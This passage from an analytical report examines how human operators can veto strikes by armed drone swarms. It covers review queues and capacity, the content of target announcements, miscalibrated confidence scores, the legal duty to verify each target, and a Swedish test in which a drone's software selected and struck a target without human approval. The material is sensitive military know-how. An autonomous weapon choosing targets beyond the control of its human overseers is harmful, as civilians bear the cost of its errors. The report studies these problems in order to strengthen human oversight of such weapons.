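Review times also change with tiredness. In Savla and Frazzoli (2009), *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, the time a person needs for a task depends on how busy they have recently been. Their earlier experiment found that people were slowest after long idle or busy periods and faster in between. A fixed review time of ten seconds is therefore too optimistic for an operator who has watched a blank screen for three hours or judged targets for an hour without a break.

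The model also treats errors in different announcements as independent. An error rate of 10 per cent could mean two wrong announcements in every burst of 20, or 20 wrong announcements in one burst out of ten because of a mislabelled map. If the operator can veto only one drone at a time, the average number of wrong strikes is the same in both cases, but in the second at least 17 of them happen together.

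The model also doesn't account for hurried reviews. If operators speed up when they see a long list, the number of logged reviews may rise while the catch rate falls.

### Which announcement to open first

When the operator cannot review every announcement, the order of review matters. Two obvious rules are to review announcements in order of arrival and to review the one with the least time left first. Both rules give the same order if every window has the same length, as *Convex comparison of service disciplines in real time queues* (2007) notes for queues in general. In a burst with equal windows, neither rule helps, because all the announcements arrive and expire together.

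If veto windows differ, there is strong support for reviewing the engagement with the nearest deadline first. *Optimal Scheduling with Strict Deadlines* proves that this rule minimises the number of lost customers under fairly general conditions. However, the rule can perform poorly under overload, according to a proof by Locke cited in *Optimal Deadline Scheduling with Commitment* (2011).

*Maximizing Service Reward for Queues with Deadlines* (Raviv and Leshem, 2018) gives an example of how handling the nearest deadline first can fail. One job expires in 10 seconds and takes 30, while another expires in 20 seconds and takes 5. The nearest-deadline rule starts the first job, and the second expires before it can start. An operator reviewing strikes in that order would lose both chances to veto, because a 30-second review cannot finish in the 10 seconds left. Raviv and Leshem propose a rule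 that also considers how long each job takes and how much it is worth, but their jobs are data packets with processing times known in advance, whereas nobody knows beforehand how long a blurred picture will take to judge.

Operators get through the most announcements by taking the quickest reviews first. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, tested this approach with people who helped robots search for victims. They compared it with showing requests one at a time in order of arrival, and with letting operators choose from an open list. Order of arrival led to fewer missed victims than quickest-first, but neither alternative did significantly better on any other measure. Each alternative also came last on at least one measure.

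Operators can evidently work well when software chooses the order in which they review images. But putting the quickest decisions first is a poor rule for vetoes, because the easy images mostly show targets that are clearly right or clearly wrong. Ambiguous targets would wait at the back of the queue, and the swarm would attack any whose veto window closed before an operator reviewed it.

A better rule is to review the riskiest engagements first, where risk is the chance that an engagement is wrong multiplied by the harm it would do. If a risk score put half of the wrong engagements in the burst among the top three, the share of wrong engagements reviewed would rise from 15 to 50 per cent. If reviewers recognised 80 per cent of those as wrong, the share caught would rise from 12 to 40 per cent.

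Research on emergency medicine supports handling high-stakes cases first when many are waiting. Jacobson (2010), in *Scheduling in Service Systems with Impatient Customers and Insights on Mass-casualty Triage*, studied patients who differ in how long they can survive untreated and how much they would gain from treatment. When there are two types of patient and treatment times have the same distribution for both, the best policy is to treat those with more to gain first once the total number of patients exceeds a threshold. With fewer patients, it can be better to start with the more urgent ones, since the others can wait.

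A triage nurse can examine the patients, but a risk score for drone targets would probably come from the same sensors and software that chose the targets. If the software confidently labels tractors as armoured vehicles, a score based on that confidence puts the tractors last in line for review. It would be safer to base the score partly on separate information, such as how close the target is to houses, and to use one in every few reviews to check a random announcement, which gives the operator some chance of finding errors that the score misses. An enemy who understood the score could also exploit it with decoys.

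### More operators

Adding operators is the only remedy that lets every attack be reviewed and still go ahead on time. Reviewing the burst of 20 within 30 seconds takes seven operators. A burst of 100 would take 34, which would defeat the aim of saving labour.

For a steady stream, fewer extra people are enough, provided they share one queue. The review of *An M/M/c queue with impatient customers* explains that the share lost with several servers can be calculated from waiting times in an ordinary queue, where nobody leaves. When the load per operator, ρ, is below 1, the share lost is (1 − ρ)Q/(1 − ρQ), where Q is the chance of waiting longer than τ in the ordinary queue. With one announcement every ten seconds and a 30-second window, two operators who share a queue leave about 2 per cent of announcements unopened. If each operator has a separate half of the swarm, they leave 10 per cent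 unopened, because one can be overwhelmed while the other has nothing to do. The result does not depend heavily on review times being exponential. *A Multiserver Queueing System with Impatient Customers* calls its solution an excellent approximation for other distributions.

These figures assume that two operators never review the same announcement, and that none is missed because each operator expects another to handle it. The software should therefore assign each announcement to a named person. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several people supervising robots together. They found that features of the task and its environment limited what a team could do, but they also found signs of spare capacity when operators coordinated.

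Spare capacity costs money, and commanders may resent it. *Remaining Loads in a PH/M/c Queue with Impatient Customers* (Swensen, 2023) describes the same trade-off between losing too many customers and having too many idle servers in telephone networks and call centres. The two operators who share a queue would each be idle about half the time. Someone reviewing efficiency might well conclude that one of them was unnecessary, but removing that person would raise the unopened share from 2 to 25 per cent.

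### Staggered announcements and caps

If there are too few operators, the swarm can space out its announcements. At one announcement every ten seconds, an operator who takes exactly ten seconds per review could review all 20 engagements, and the last window would close after 220 seconds. Because real review times vary, the gaps should be longer than the average review.

Savla and Frazzoli suggest a more flexible rule, in which software gives the operator the next task only when a measure of recent workload is below a threshold. They prove that no other timing rule can keep up with a higher arrival rate. If operators slow down sharply when overworked, they complete more tasks with short breaks than by working continuously. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) reports that a threshold rule is also best in a later model where the operator's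 speed changes during a task.

A swarm can stagger its announcements and still attack all its targets at once. If it identifies them 200 seconds before the strike, the operator can review them one by one while the drones approach. The first review would be about three minutes old by the time of the attack, so someone would have to check that target again. This method fails if the swarm finds its targets only on arrival.

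A cap limits how many announcements can be open at once. With a cap of three and a 30-second window, the swarm announces the 20 engagements in seven rounds, and the last round closes after 210 seconds. The cap's advantage over a fixed schedule is that it automatically slows the announcements if designers lengthen the window. However, the operator sees only three targets at a time, and so cannot begin with the riskiest unless the software has already ranked them.

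Neither remedy stops an attack when nobody is watching. If the operator has collapsed, a swarm with a cap of three still carries out three attacks every 30 seconds.

### Holding what nobody has opened

The swarm could instead hold each attack until an operator has opened its announcement and had enough time to review it, though the countdown would still run. The table compares this rule with the other remedies for the burst of 20, assuming every review takes ten seconds.

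| Remedy | Reviewed before attack | Time of last attack | If nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 20 | 30 seconds | 20 attacks in 30 seconds |
| Seven operators | 20 of 20 | 30 seconds | 20 attacks in 30 seconds |
| One announcement every 10 seconds | 20 of 20 | 220 seconds | 20 attacks in 220 seconds |
| Cap of three open announcements | 20 of 20 | 210 seconds | 20 attacks in 210 seconds |
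| Hold unopened engagements | 20 of 20 | 200 seconds | No attacks |

The hold rule makes the scheme partly management by consent, because every attack now needs a human act. But that act is only opening the announcement, not approving the attack, so an operator who opens a picture and then freezes or turns to answer a radio call has still released the drone to attack.

The cost is delay. Suppose that targets stay for 60 seconds on average, two of the 20 are wrong, and the operator recognises 80 per cent of the wrong ones under review. Suppose also that each drone attacks when its original window ends or when its review ends, whichever is later, and that the operator vetoes no right targets. These assumptions give the following averages:

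| Scheme | Right targets hit | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|
| Timed veto, one operator | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| Timed veto, four operators | 10.9 | 0.6 |
| Hold unopened, one operator | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Hold unopened, four operators | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With one operator, the hold rule prevents about nine-tenths of the wrong strikes but also loses more than half of the right ones, because most targets leave before the operator gets to them. With four operators, it loses only about one in eleven of the right strikes. A force can therefore have both speed and a real check if it has enough operators.

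Operators could defeat the rule by opening announcements in quick succession to clear the backlog, especially if a commander is asking why the drones are circling. Designers could show one picture at a time and keep each on the screen for a minimum period. That would prevent the fastest clicking but would not ensure that operators think about what they see.

A force that has accepted the delay seems to have little reason not to require the operator's consent. The operator is already looking at the target, and pressing "approve" might add a second to a ten-second review. An attack would then no longer go ahead just because the operator was unsure or distracted. The main military argument against requiring consent is still the risk of losing the radio link, but that argument applies only if the drone is allowed to attack without a link.

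An interceptor drone does not have time to wait for someone to open its announcement before it fires, but a swarm hunting vehicles on a road usually does. Any targets the swarm loses by waiting are ones that nobody had checked.

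## What must an announcement show for a veto to be possible?

An operator who opens an announcement in time and studies it for ten seconds still cannot spot a mistake if the screen would look the same with the wrong target. US policy calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, but a message such as "armoured vehicle, 94%" is easy to understand and still gives the operator nothing to check.

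Each item in a fuller announcement helps the operator catch a different kind of error.

| What the announcement shows | Error the operator can catch |
|---|---|
| Picture of the target | The software has mistaken a tractor for an armoured vehicle |
| Age of the picture | The target has moved, or people have arrived since |
| Claimed class | The software has identified the object correctly, but it is not a permitted target, such as a military ambulance |
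| Evidence for the class | The label depends on one blurred frame or one sensor |
| Location | The target is outside the permitted area or close to friendly troops |
| People and protected sites nearby | The truck is military but is parked beside a clinic |
| Expected weapon effect | The blast would reach the clinic, or the warhead is larger than the target needs |
| Time left | The operator is about to start a review that cannot finish in time |
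| What happens after a veto | The operator thinks the attack is off, but another drone takes over the target |

The last row matters more for a swarm than for a single drone. If a veto stops only the drone that made the announcement, the target stays on the shared list and the swarm may assign another drone to it. The veto should therefore apply to the target, and the screen should show for how long. Operators also need to know whether the drone will circle and announce the strike again after a veto. If it will, they can veto whenever they are in doubt, but they may hesitate if they expect to lose the target for good.

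The age on the screen has to be the age of the original sighting. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which two drones and a ground vehicle responded to an intruding drone. Each sensor reading carried its source, a confidence value, a time and an expiry time. But when the software combined several readings into a confirmed threat, it stamped the result with the current time, so camera evidence up to about two seconds old counted as new for another ten seconds. Two seconds hardly matter for a parked truck, but if every drone in a chain restamped what it passed on, an old sighting could look current.

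### A combine harvester labelled as a tank

If a drone announces "armoured vehicle, 94%" and starts a 30-second countdown, an operator who sees only that message has no reason to object.

A picture raises some doubt. It shows a boxy vehicle with a long tube along one side, which could be a gun, but the ground behind the vehicle is paler than the ground in front. The track history, a line on the map showing where the vehicle has been, removes that doubt. For the past 40 minutes the vehicle has driven up and down a field in parallel strips at about 5 kilometres an hour. It is a combine harvester, the tube is the arm that unloads the grain, and the pale ground is stubble.

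The swarm had all of this information when it made the announcement, but the designers chose to send only the label. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) points out that software filters, combines, scores and ranks information before operators see it. Designers therefore decide in advance which mistakes an operator can notice.

A track history helps only if the swarm has watched the target for long enough. A drone that has just arrived might have five seconds of track, which would look much the same for a harvester and a tank. The announcement should give the track's length so that the operator doesn't read too much into a short one.

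### Why a confidence score misleads

A confidence score is supposed to be the probability that the label is right. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 90 of every 100 objects scored at 90 per cent belong to the labelled class. But scores that are calibrated in testing may not stay calibrated in use.

Suppose that half the vehicles in the test were military. A score of 90 per cent then means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is military. If the swarm goes on to search farmland where only one vehicle in 20 is military, the odds before looking are 1 to 19 instead of even. The same picture now gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32 per cent. The screen would still show 90 per cent, although two out of three such vehicles would be civilian. (The numbers are illustrative, and assume that each kind of vehicle looks the same in both places.)

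Unfamiliar objects cause a different problem. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* that vision software usually recognizes only the types of object in its training data. If those types are tanks, trucks and cars, the software has to label a harvester as one of them, and the score may not reveal how poor the fit is. Their design, for search and rescue, can mark an object as "unknown" and pass it to a language model. In their example, the model was asked twice whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist who had been riding a red one, and it answered yes once and no once.

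Some scores are not measured probabilities. In the same design, the language model rates a clue's relevance as high, medium or low, and the software converts these ratings to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. That is reasonable for a planning formula, but an operator who saw "80%" on a screen would probably assume that someone had counted successes and failures.

Agreement between drones can make an unreliable score look more reliable. If three drones each mislabel one vehicle in ten and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same vehicle once in 1,000 cases. If all three rely on one drone's faulty camera, they will all be wrong once in ten. An announcement should therefore list the original sightings instead of counting the drones that agree. The software that Borghoff and colleagues tested traces each command back to the raw observations. It also requires evidence of the same threat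 from radar, radio detection and a camera. In simulation, it blocked every mission that conflicting evidence should have stopped. Different types of sensor are less likely to share a fault, but requiring all three means the swarm can act only where all three work.

Even an accurate confidence score may not help people find errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on each mission. Software recommended one of them and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers told them meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence. When the label was "highly" confident, students accepted more of the right advice but also more of the wrong advice. Overall, students who saw the labels were no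 better at telling right advice from wrong than students who did not.

The score changed how willing people were to agree but did not help them judge. This is a serious weakness for a swarm, because the errors that most need a human to catch them are those the software makes with high confidence. In a more encouraging earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, which the same article reviews, pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including the advice that was right.

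### Showing the reasons

Researchers call a display transparent when it lets people see what a machine is doing and why. Much of the work on drones follows the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its first level of information covers the machine's current state, goal and plan; the second covers its reasoning; and the third covers its predictions and their uncertainty. For a strike, level 1 might be "attack this vehicle in 30 seconds". Level 2 would add the features and movements used to classify the vehicle, and level 3 would add the likely blast area and any uncertainty about the target.

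Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the model with people who directed several unmanned vehicles (*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, 2016). For each mission, software recommended a plan and a backup. The first plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the software did not account for something in the commander's intentions or in intelligence reports. The following rates come from figures in Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (2017).

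| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Neither response time nor workload rose. In the last column, the one that matters for a veto, the statements of uncertainty helped at least as much as the reasoning did. These statements were about specific unknowns, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, which gave participants something to think about that a percentage would not.

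*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that Stowers and others later repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen. People again did best with the most information, but this time they took significantly longer. The same article cites a study by Helldin and others on classifying targets, a task closer to a strike decision. People classified targets more accurately when they were shown the accuracy and uncertainty of the sensors, but they were slower and had a higher workload.

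More information can also do harm. Wright and others had people guide a convoy with software that recommended route changes. When the software gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it also gave how old the report was, such as one hour, most of that benefit disappeared. Chen's team suspects that the age was hard to interpret, since an hour-old report of fog might no longer be accurate.

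This casts doubt on the advice to show a picture's age, and a warning about old data also did not help in Bryant and Smith's checkpoint experiment. If the drone cannot send a live picture, blanking out an old one would be safer than showing its age in the corner of the screen.

### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

In the 2024 experiment with students, half of the missions came with a fuller display that showed how the software had scored each vehicle. This display also made the software's mistakes visible. For instance, if the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart. Students had up to 25 seconds to compare the map with the chart.

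With the fuller display, they accepted more right advice, decided faster and reported less workload. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the software in general. In an earlier study, from 2021, Bhaskara and other colleagues found that adding explanation led people to reject less of the wrong advice.

The 2024 display was a success by the usual measures, because three-quarters of the advice was right and people accepted more of it. The same result would be close to a failure for a veto display. Under a timed veto, right engagements go ahead even if the operator does nothing, so the fuller display could only help by reducing mistaken vetoes. Anyone who tests an announcement should therefore count wrong engagements stopped separately from right engagements left alone.

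Explanations helped people reject wrong advice in Mercado's experiment but not in this one, possibly because the errors had different sources. Mercado's participants knew things that the software had missed, so they could spot the gap in its reasoning. The students had to find slips in the software's own calculation, which takes patient checking. The difference may also depend on how often the software was wrong. A 2023 study by Gegoff and others, summarised in the 2024 article, found that fuller displays helped people reject wrong advice when the software was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable. People seem to check explanations less closely when they expect them to be right. If so, explanations would help least with the swarms a military would want to buy, those that are wrong only occasionally.

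Leaving out the label might make operators look harder, but it could also make their decisions worse. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that people studied the supporting information more closely when the software made no recommendation. But they were also slower and less accurate, and the extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

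### More content, fewer reviews

A fuller announcement can improve each review and still leave the operator stopping no more wrong attacks. In the scenario of 20 simultaneous announcements with a 30-second window, suppose that a bare announcement takes ten seconds to review and a fuller one 15. Mercado's rejection rates of 55 and 81 per cent can stand in for recognition, purely as an illustration. The operator finishes three short reviews or two long ones:

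- short: 3/20 × 0.55 = 8.3 per cent of wrong engagements caught
- long: 2/20 × 0.81 = 8.1 per cent caught

The extra content has not helped. If the fuller announcement also took only ten seconds, the operator would catch 12 per cent. When there is only one announcement, the operator should have the fuller version, because 15 seconds fits easily into the window.

A more informative announcement can't make up for a window that is too short. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about unmanned vehicles. Participants were less accurate with 12 seconds. A fuller display improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure.

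Chen's team suggested that someone in a hurry might need to see only the proposed action and the expected outcome. Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this. Leaving out the reasoning would be a poor choice for target recognition, because the operator in the harvester example would see the planned attack and the blast area but not the parallel tracks.

### Layouts that save time

The most obvious compromise is to put the essentials on the first screen and the rest behind a button. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments, the first with 73 students. Participants could choose the fuller display for each mission and did so 41 per cent of the time. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed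 display.

Layering works only if operators can tell when they need the next layer. A harvester mislabelled "armoured vehicle, 94%" looks like an easy case, so the operator would probably never open the track history. The first layer must therefore show any evidence that the label could be wrong, along with any people nearby. The second can hold details that operators need only once they are suspicious, such as sensor settings.

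Software can also flag facts that do not fit the label. In the study by Porat and colleagues, such flags helped operators check drones faster, but farm traffic lacks the known normal ranges that engine temperatures have. In the software described by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, one stage lists safety, ethical and legal concerns about a proposed plan, and another decides which need a human. A strike system could similarly flag "moving in parallel strips" or "clinic 80 metres away", but operators might take the absence of a flag as an all-clear. Flags would be more useful if they drew on information that was not used to produce the label, such as a land-use map.

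A map that groups the announcements can reveal errors that no single picture does. Twenty "armoured vehicles" spread evenly over 20 fields look wrong at a glance, as do 20 labels that all trace back to one drone's camera. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested the closest recent design, a tool for inspecting buildings, with six professional drone pilots. The pilot sees a three-dimensional model of the area through a headset, with a flat overview map and a status board beside it. The selected drone appears in detail and the others as simple markers.

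The pilots kept track of five to ten drones. With larger fleets of up to 15, they tended to wait for alerts. That may be acceptable for inspecting walls, but in a veto scheme it would mean relying on the software to flag its own mistakes. The pilots also disliked an early version that automatically zoomed in on and followed a selected drone, because they lost sight of the rest of the mission. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a gentler zoom. An operator who needs to examine one target while 19 other countdowns run would have the same difficulty.

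Nobody has published a test of these layouts for strike decisions. For a ten-second review, a sensible first screen would show a live picture beside the vehicle's track, with the label and the strongest evidence against that label underneath. The map, next to the countdown, would circle the blast area and show anyone inside it. Designers could compare this screen with one that shows only the label by planting the same errors in both and counting how many operators stop the strike before the window closes.

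## Can one decision cover many engagements?

One operator needs 200 seconds to review all 20 announcements in the scenario. A commander who cannot wait that long, or find more operators, may let one decision cover many engagements. Under a group veto, the swarm announces a list of targets, and one button press cancels all the attacks. With sampling, the operator checks a few announcements and releases the rest if those look right. With advance approval, before the swarm has found any targets, a commander permits attacks on a type of target within a set area and period.

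### One veto for a whole list

A group veto saves button presses, but it does not shorten the time needed to judge each target. With 20 targets in a 30-second window, the operator still has only a second and a half for each. A group veto is most useful when the whole list is wrong for the same reason. For example, an operator who sees 20 "armoured vehicles" spread over 20 fields may realise that the swarm has misidentified farm vehicles, and can stop every attack at once.

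A single decision for the whole group works badly when only one target is wrong. An operator who spots a farmer's tractor listed with 19 tanks must either veto all 20 strikes or let the swarm attack the farmer too. If a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a right strike does good, as in the earlier example, letting the group go ahead has a net value of 19 − 10 = 9 right strikes. The operator would therefore be under pressure to stay silent, although the law forbids knowingly attacking the farmer. The screen should let the operator remove one target and leave the others, whether the list comes from the swarm or is what US policy calls a "specific target group".

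One decision can also approve a list of targets, as in Auterion's live-fire test at Camp Blanding, where one operator authorised strikes on three. A person can examine three targets properly before approving them. Auterion's Lorenz Meier told Resilience Media that the company had already shown swarms of 22 systems with the US Marine Corps and expected much higher numbers. Examining 22 targets at ten seconds each would take nearly four minutes, but the operator could still approve them all as quickly as three.

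### What three checks can reveal

If two of the 20 engagements are wrong and the operator checks three at random, the chance that all three are right is 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18, or 72 per cent. The operator therefore has a 28 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong engagement.

| Announcements checked | Time needed | Chance of seeing a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 seconds | 28% |
| 6 | 60 seconds | 52% |
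| 10 | 100 seconds | 76% |
| 16 | 160 seconds | 97% |

These figures hold only if the operator recognises every error. If the operator recognises 80 per cent of errors, the chance of catching at least one with three checks falls to 23 per cent.

Checking a sample of targets protects the unchecked ones only if finding an error changes what happens to them. If the operator vetoes only the errors found, an average of 1.76 wrong strikes still go ahead. If one error cancels the whole group, that average falls to 1.54, but the swarm also loses an average of 4.1 right strikes, or about 19 for each additional wrong strike prevented.

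A clean sample is weak evidence that the rest are right. Even if half of the 20 engagements were wrong, three random checks would find no errors about one time in ten.

### When the errors share a cause

Sampling works much better when one fault affects the whole group. In the earlier example of a mislabelled map, one burst in ten is entirely wrong and the rest contain no errors. Any announcement the operator opens in the bad burst will be wrong. If the operator recognises the error and cancels the group, that stops all 20 wrong strikes and no right ones.

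If an operator has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a mislabelled tractor, checking three would catch the fault 99 per cent of the time, provided each check gave a fresh chance to notice it. But 20 mislabelled tractors may all look alike, and an operator fooled by one could be fooled by all of them. The chance of catching the fault would then stay at 80 per cent however many the operator checked.

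A fault may also affect only part of the group. Suppose four drones supply five sightings each, and a faulty camera makes all five from one drone wrong. Three random checks have a 60 per cent chance of including at least one wrong sighting. If the operator takes the three from different drones, the chance rises to 75 per cent, and a fourth check, from the remaining drone, is certain to find the fault if the first three missed it. An operator who finds an error should hold every strike based on that camera's sightings, which protects more people than a single veto and stops fewer correct strikes than cancelling the whole group.

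Checking the riskiest engagements first can also help. If each of the two wrong engagements has an even chance of ranking among the top three, independently of the other, the operator has a 75 per cent chance of seeing at least one. This order also fits the law, since CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* explains that a higher risk to civilians generally calls for more care. However, the operator could then infer little about the other 17 from three clean checks, because those three were selected by risk score rather than at random.

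### What counts as one attack

The main treaty on these questions is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but there is wide agreement that customary law also requires attackers to take certain precautions. There is some dispute about how extensive these must be.

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Both a sniper's single shot and a raid by 100 bombers fit that definition, so it does not settle whether 20 drone strikes are one attack or 20.

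There is a good case for treating many engagements as one attack. A commander may have planned the strikes together with a single aim, such as stopping a convoy, and ten shells fired at that convoy would normally count as one attack. Some targets also matter only in combination, since destroying two of an enemy's three radars may achieve little. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from the attack as a whole.

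The case against letting one decision cover many engagements is that each drone strikes its own target, perhaps kilometres from the others, and an operator could call off one strike without affecting the rest. Someone planning an artillery attack on a convoy has usually identified the convoy, but a swarm may compile a list of targets that no person has seen.

The answer matters most for proportionality. Article 51 bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose 19 trucks are in open country and one is beside a crowded clinic. If each strike is a separate attack, the value of destroying that one truck has to justify the harm at the clinic. If all 20 strikes are one attack, the same harm could seem small compared with the value of destroying all 20 trucks.

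Grouping does much less to reduce the duty to verify targets. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its "objectives" are military. The plural means that every target needs verification, even if there is only one attack. The article also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. If 20 strikes were one attack in every respect, discovering that one target was a civilian tractor could stop all of them, which is presumably not what supporters of grouping want. The sensible reading is that one decision can launch many strikes, but the attacker still has to verify each target and call off any strike whose target turns out not to be military.

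Article 51 also bans as indiscriminate any bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, or a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. An example is bombing a whole district because it contains three barracks. A swarm that aims one drone at each barracks treats them as separate objectives, even if one person approved all three strikes. But an order to destroy whatever looks military in the district comes closer to breaking the ban, because the commander has treated the district as the target and left the software to find the objectives inside it. The ban does not apply outside populated areas, although every attack must still be directed at a specific military objective.

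Reviewing only a sample of targets is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify unless something other than the operator has checked the rest. Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but not that a human perform it, so sufficiently reliable software could verify the targets. On that view, the operator reviews a sample to test the software. But whether verification is feasible cannot depend only on the countdown. If the drones could safely circle for 200 seconds, the force's choice of a 30-second window does not make reviewing all 20 targets infeasible.

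### Approving the place instead of the target

With advance approval, a human makes the decision before launch. Michael Carey, who leads the American Society for AI, makes the case for it in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He argues that approving each strike requires a radio link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. In his view, an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is only signing off on the machine's choices.

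Carey wants commanders to make two decisions on the record, with time to deliberate. First, they would select a program, which defines the types of target a drone may attack, the rules it must apply and how much it may do alone. Second, they would divide the map into cells, give each cell a risk rating and limit autonomy within it for a fixed period. Each type of drone would carry a certified rating for how reliably it can run each program.

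In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could attack a defined type of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and any other would need direct human control. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could change its behaviour at a cell boundary without a radio signal. When the permitted period ended, it would drop to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new designation. Navigation errors grow when satellite signals are jammed, so a drone that could not fix its position accurately enough for a cell should not be allowed to operate alone there.

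Armed forces already use parts of this system. They open and close "kill boxes", areas where aircraft may attack under relaxed rules, and mark places where nobody may fire. Aegis crews choose doctrines before a threat arrives. Carey argues that a doctrine alone is not enough for a drone, which may fly over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in one sortie.

Carey is right that three careful decisions about an area can protect more people than 20 hurried glances at targets. A map that excludes farmland would also keep most tractors off the swarm's target list. But he goes too far when he writes that a safeguard that survives only in ideal conditions "is worse than none at all". A veto that stops 12 per cent of wrong strikes is better than no veto, provided that commanders do not rely on it to permit more dangerous missions.

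Classifying areas on the map can also create a backlog. Carey cites a Ukrainian commander's description of a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front, in which drones make movement close to suicidal. Suppose one side of this zone, along 10 kilometres of front, is divided into 250 cells of one square kilometre, and a person needs five minutes to classify each. One person would need nearly 21 hours to classify them all. If each designation lasts two hours, keeping the map current takes 11 people working without a break.

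Carey answers that commanders can choose cells large enough for people to review properly, and that software may draft the map. One person could review ten cells of 25 square kilometres in 50 minutes, but each would be much more likely than a small cell to contain a house. If software drafts 250 small cells and a tired officer accepts them all, signing the map means no more than signing off on each strike would have.

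### The Swedish drone that chose its own target

In a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone's software chose a target after people had set the limits. Amir (2026) reported in the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, an article on the technology site TechRadar, that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on that article, gives more detail. BAE Systems' ALMA drone, running software from the Swedish company Scaleout, found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the parameters and pressed the start button. A standby pilot kept a continuous link but never intervened.

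The companies' own statements only partly match this account. InternetUA notes that BAE's press release on the three-day event in Karlskoga did not mention the strike. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes an "arctic strike demonstration" at Karlskoga with no operator in the loop while the drone pursued its target. But it names a different drone, the Airolit S1, lists the target types as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, and does not mention a human-drawn map. It may describe another flight.

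"NATO-backed" also suggests a larger role than NATO is known to have had. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) reports that NATO's start-up accelerator, DIANA, selected Scaleout in February 2025. Scaleout describes its DIANA project as a way to update recognition models on devices in the field, which is not a strike test. JATEC's *19th NATO Innovation Challenge Explores Persistent Airfield Denial* reports that human control remained part of the proposals in a separate NATO contest on keeping enemy airfields out of use.

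According to Scaleout, the software chooses the target by scoring everything the drone has detected. It keeps updating the ranking, so a new object can replace the chosen target in mid-flight without anyone's approval. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit once it detects the target again with enough confidence. The commander has therefore approved a scoring formula and may not know which vehicle the software will select.

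That formula has legal consequences. *Precautions in attack*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes a duty to select the objective that endangers civilians least when there is a choice. Scaleout mentions that targets vary in object class, number of sightings and the software's confidence, but does not mention danger to civilians. A force using such a ranking would have to add that factor, and the drone would need a reliable way to measure it.

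### Who enters after the approval

The strongest objection to advance approval is that a commander cannot know who will be in the area when the drone attacks. Under Article 52, an object is a lawful target only if attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A truck that was a lawful target at noon may be carrying refugees an hour later. Article 41 protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, and a commander who approves strikes on "enemy soldiers in this cell" cannot know in advance which soldiers those will be.

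Shorter permissions reduce this risk but do not remove it. Suppose that civilians enter an empty cell at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that someone enters within two hours is 18 per cent, and within 30 minutes it is only 5 per cent. But if 20 such cells are open for 30 minutes, the chance that someone enters at least one of them is 63 per cent. (These figures are illustrative.)

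A commander who learns that a family has entered a cell can close that cell on the map, but a drone that has lost its link will keep using the old map until the permission expires. Carey criticises program selection for the same dependence on a link. His map solves the problem for changes that people foresaw before launch, such as a boundary or a closing time, but not for unforeseen ones, such as the family's arrival.

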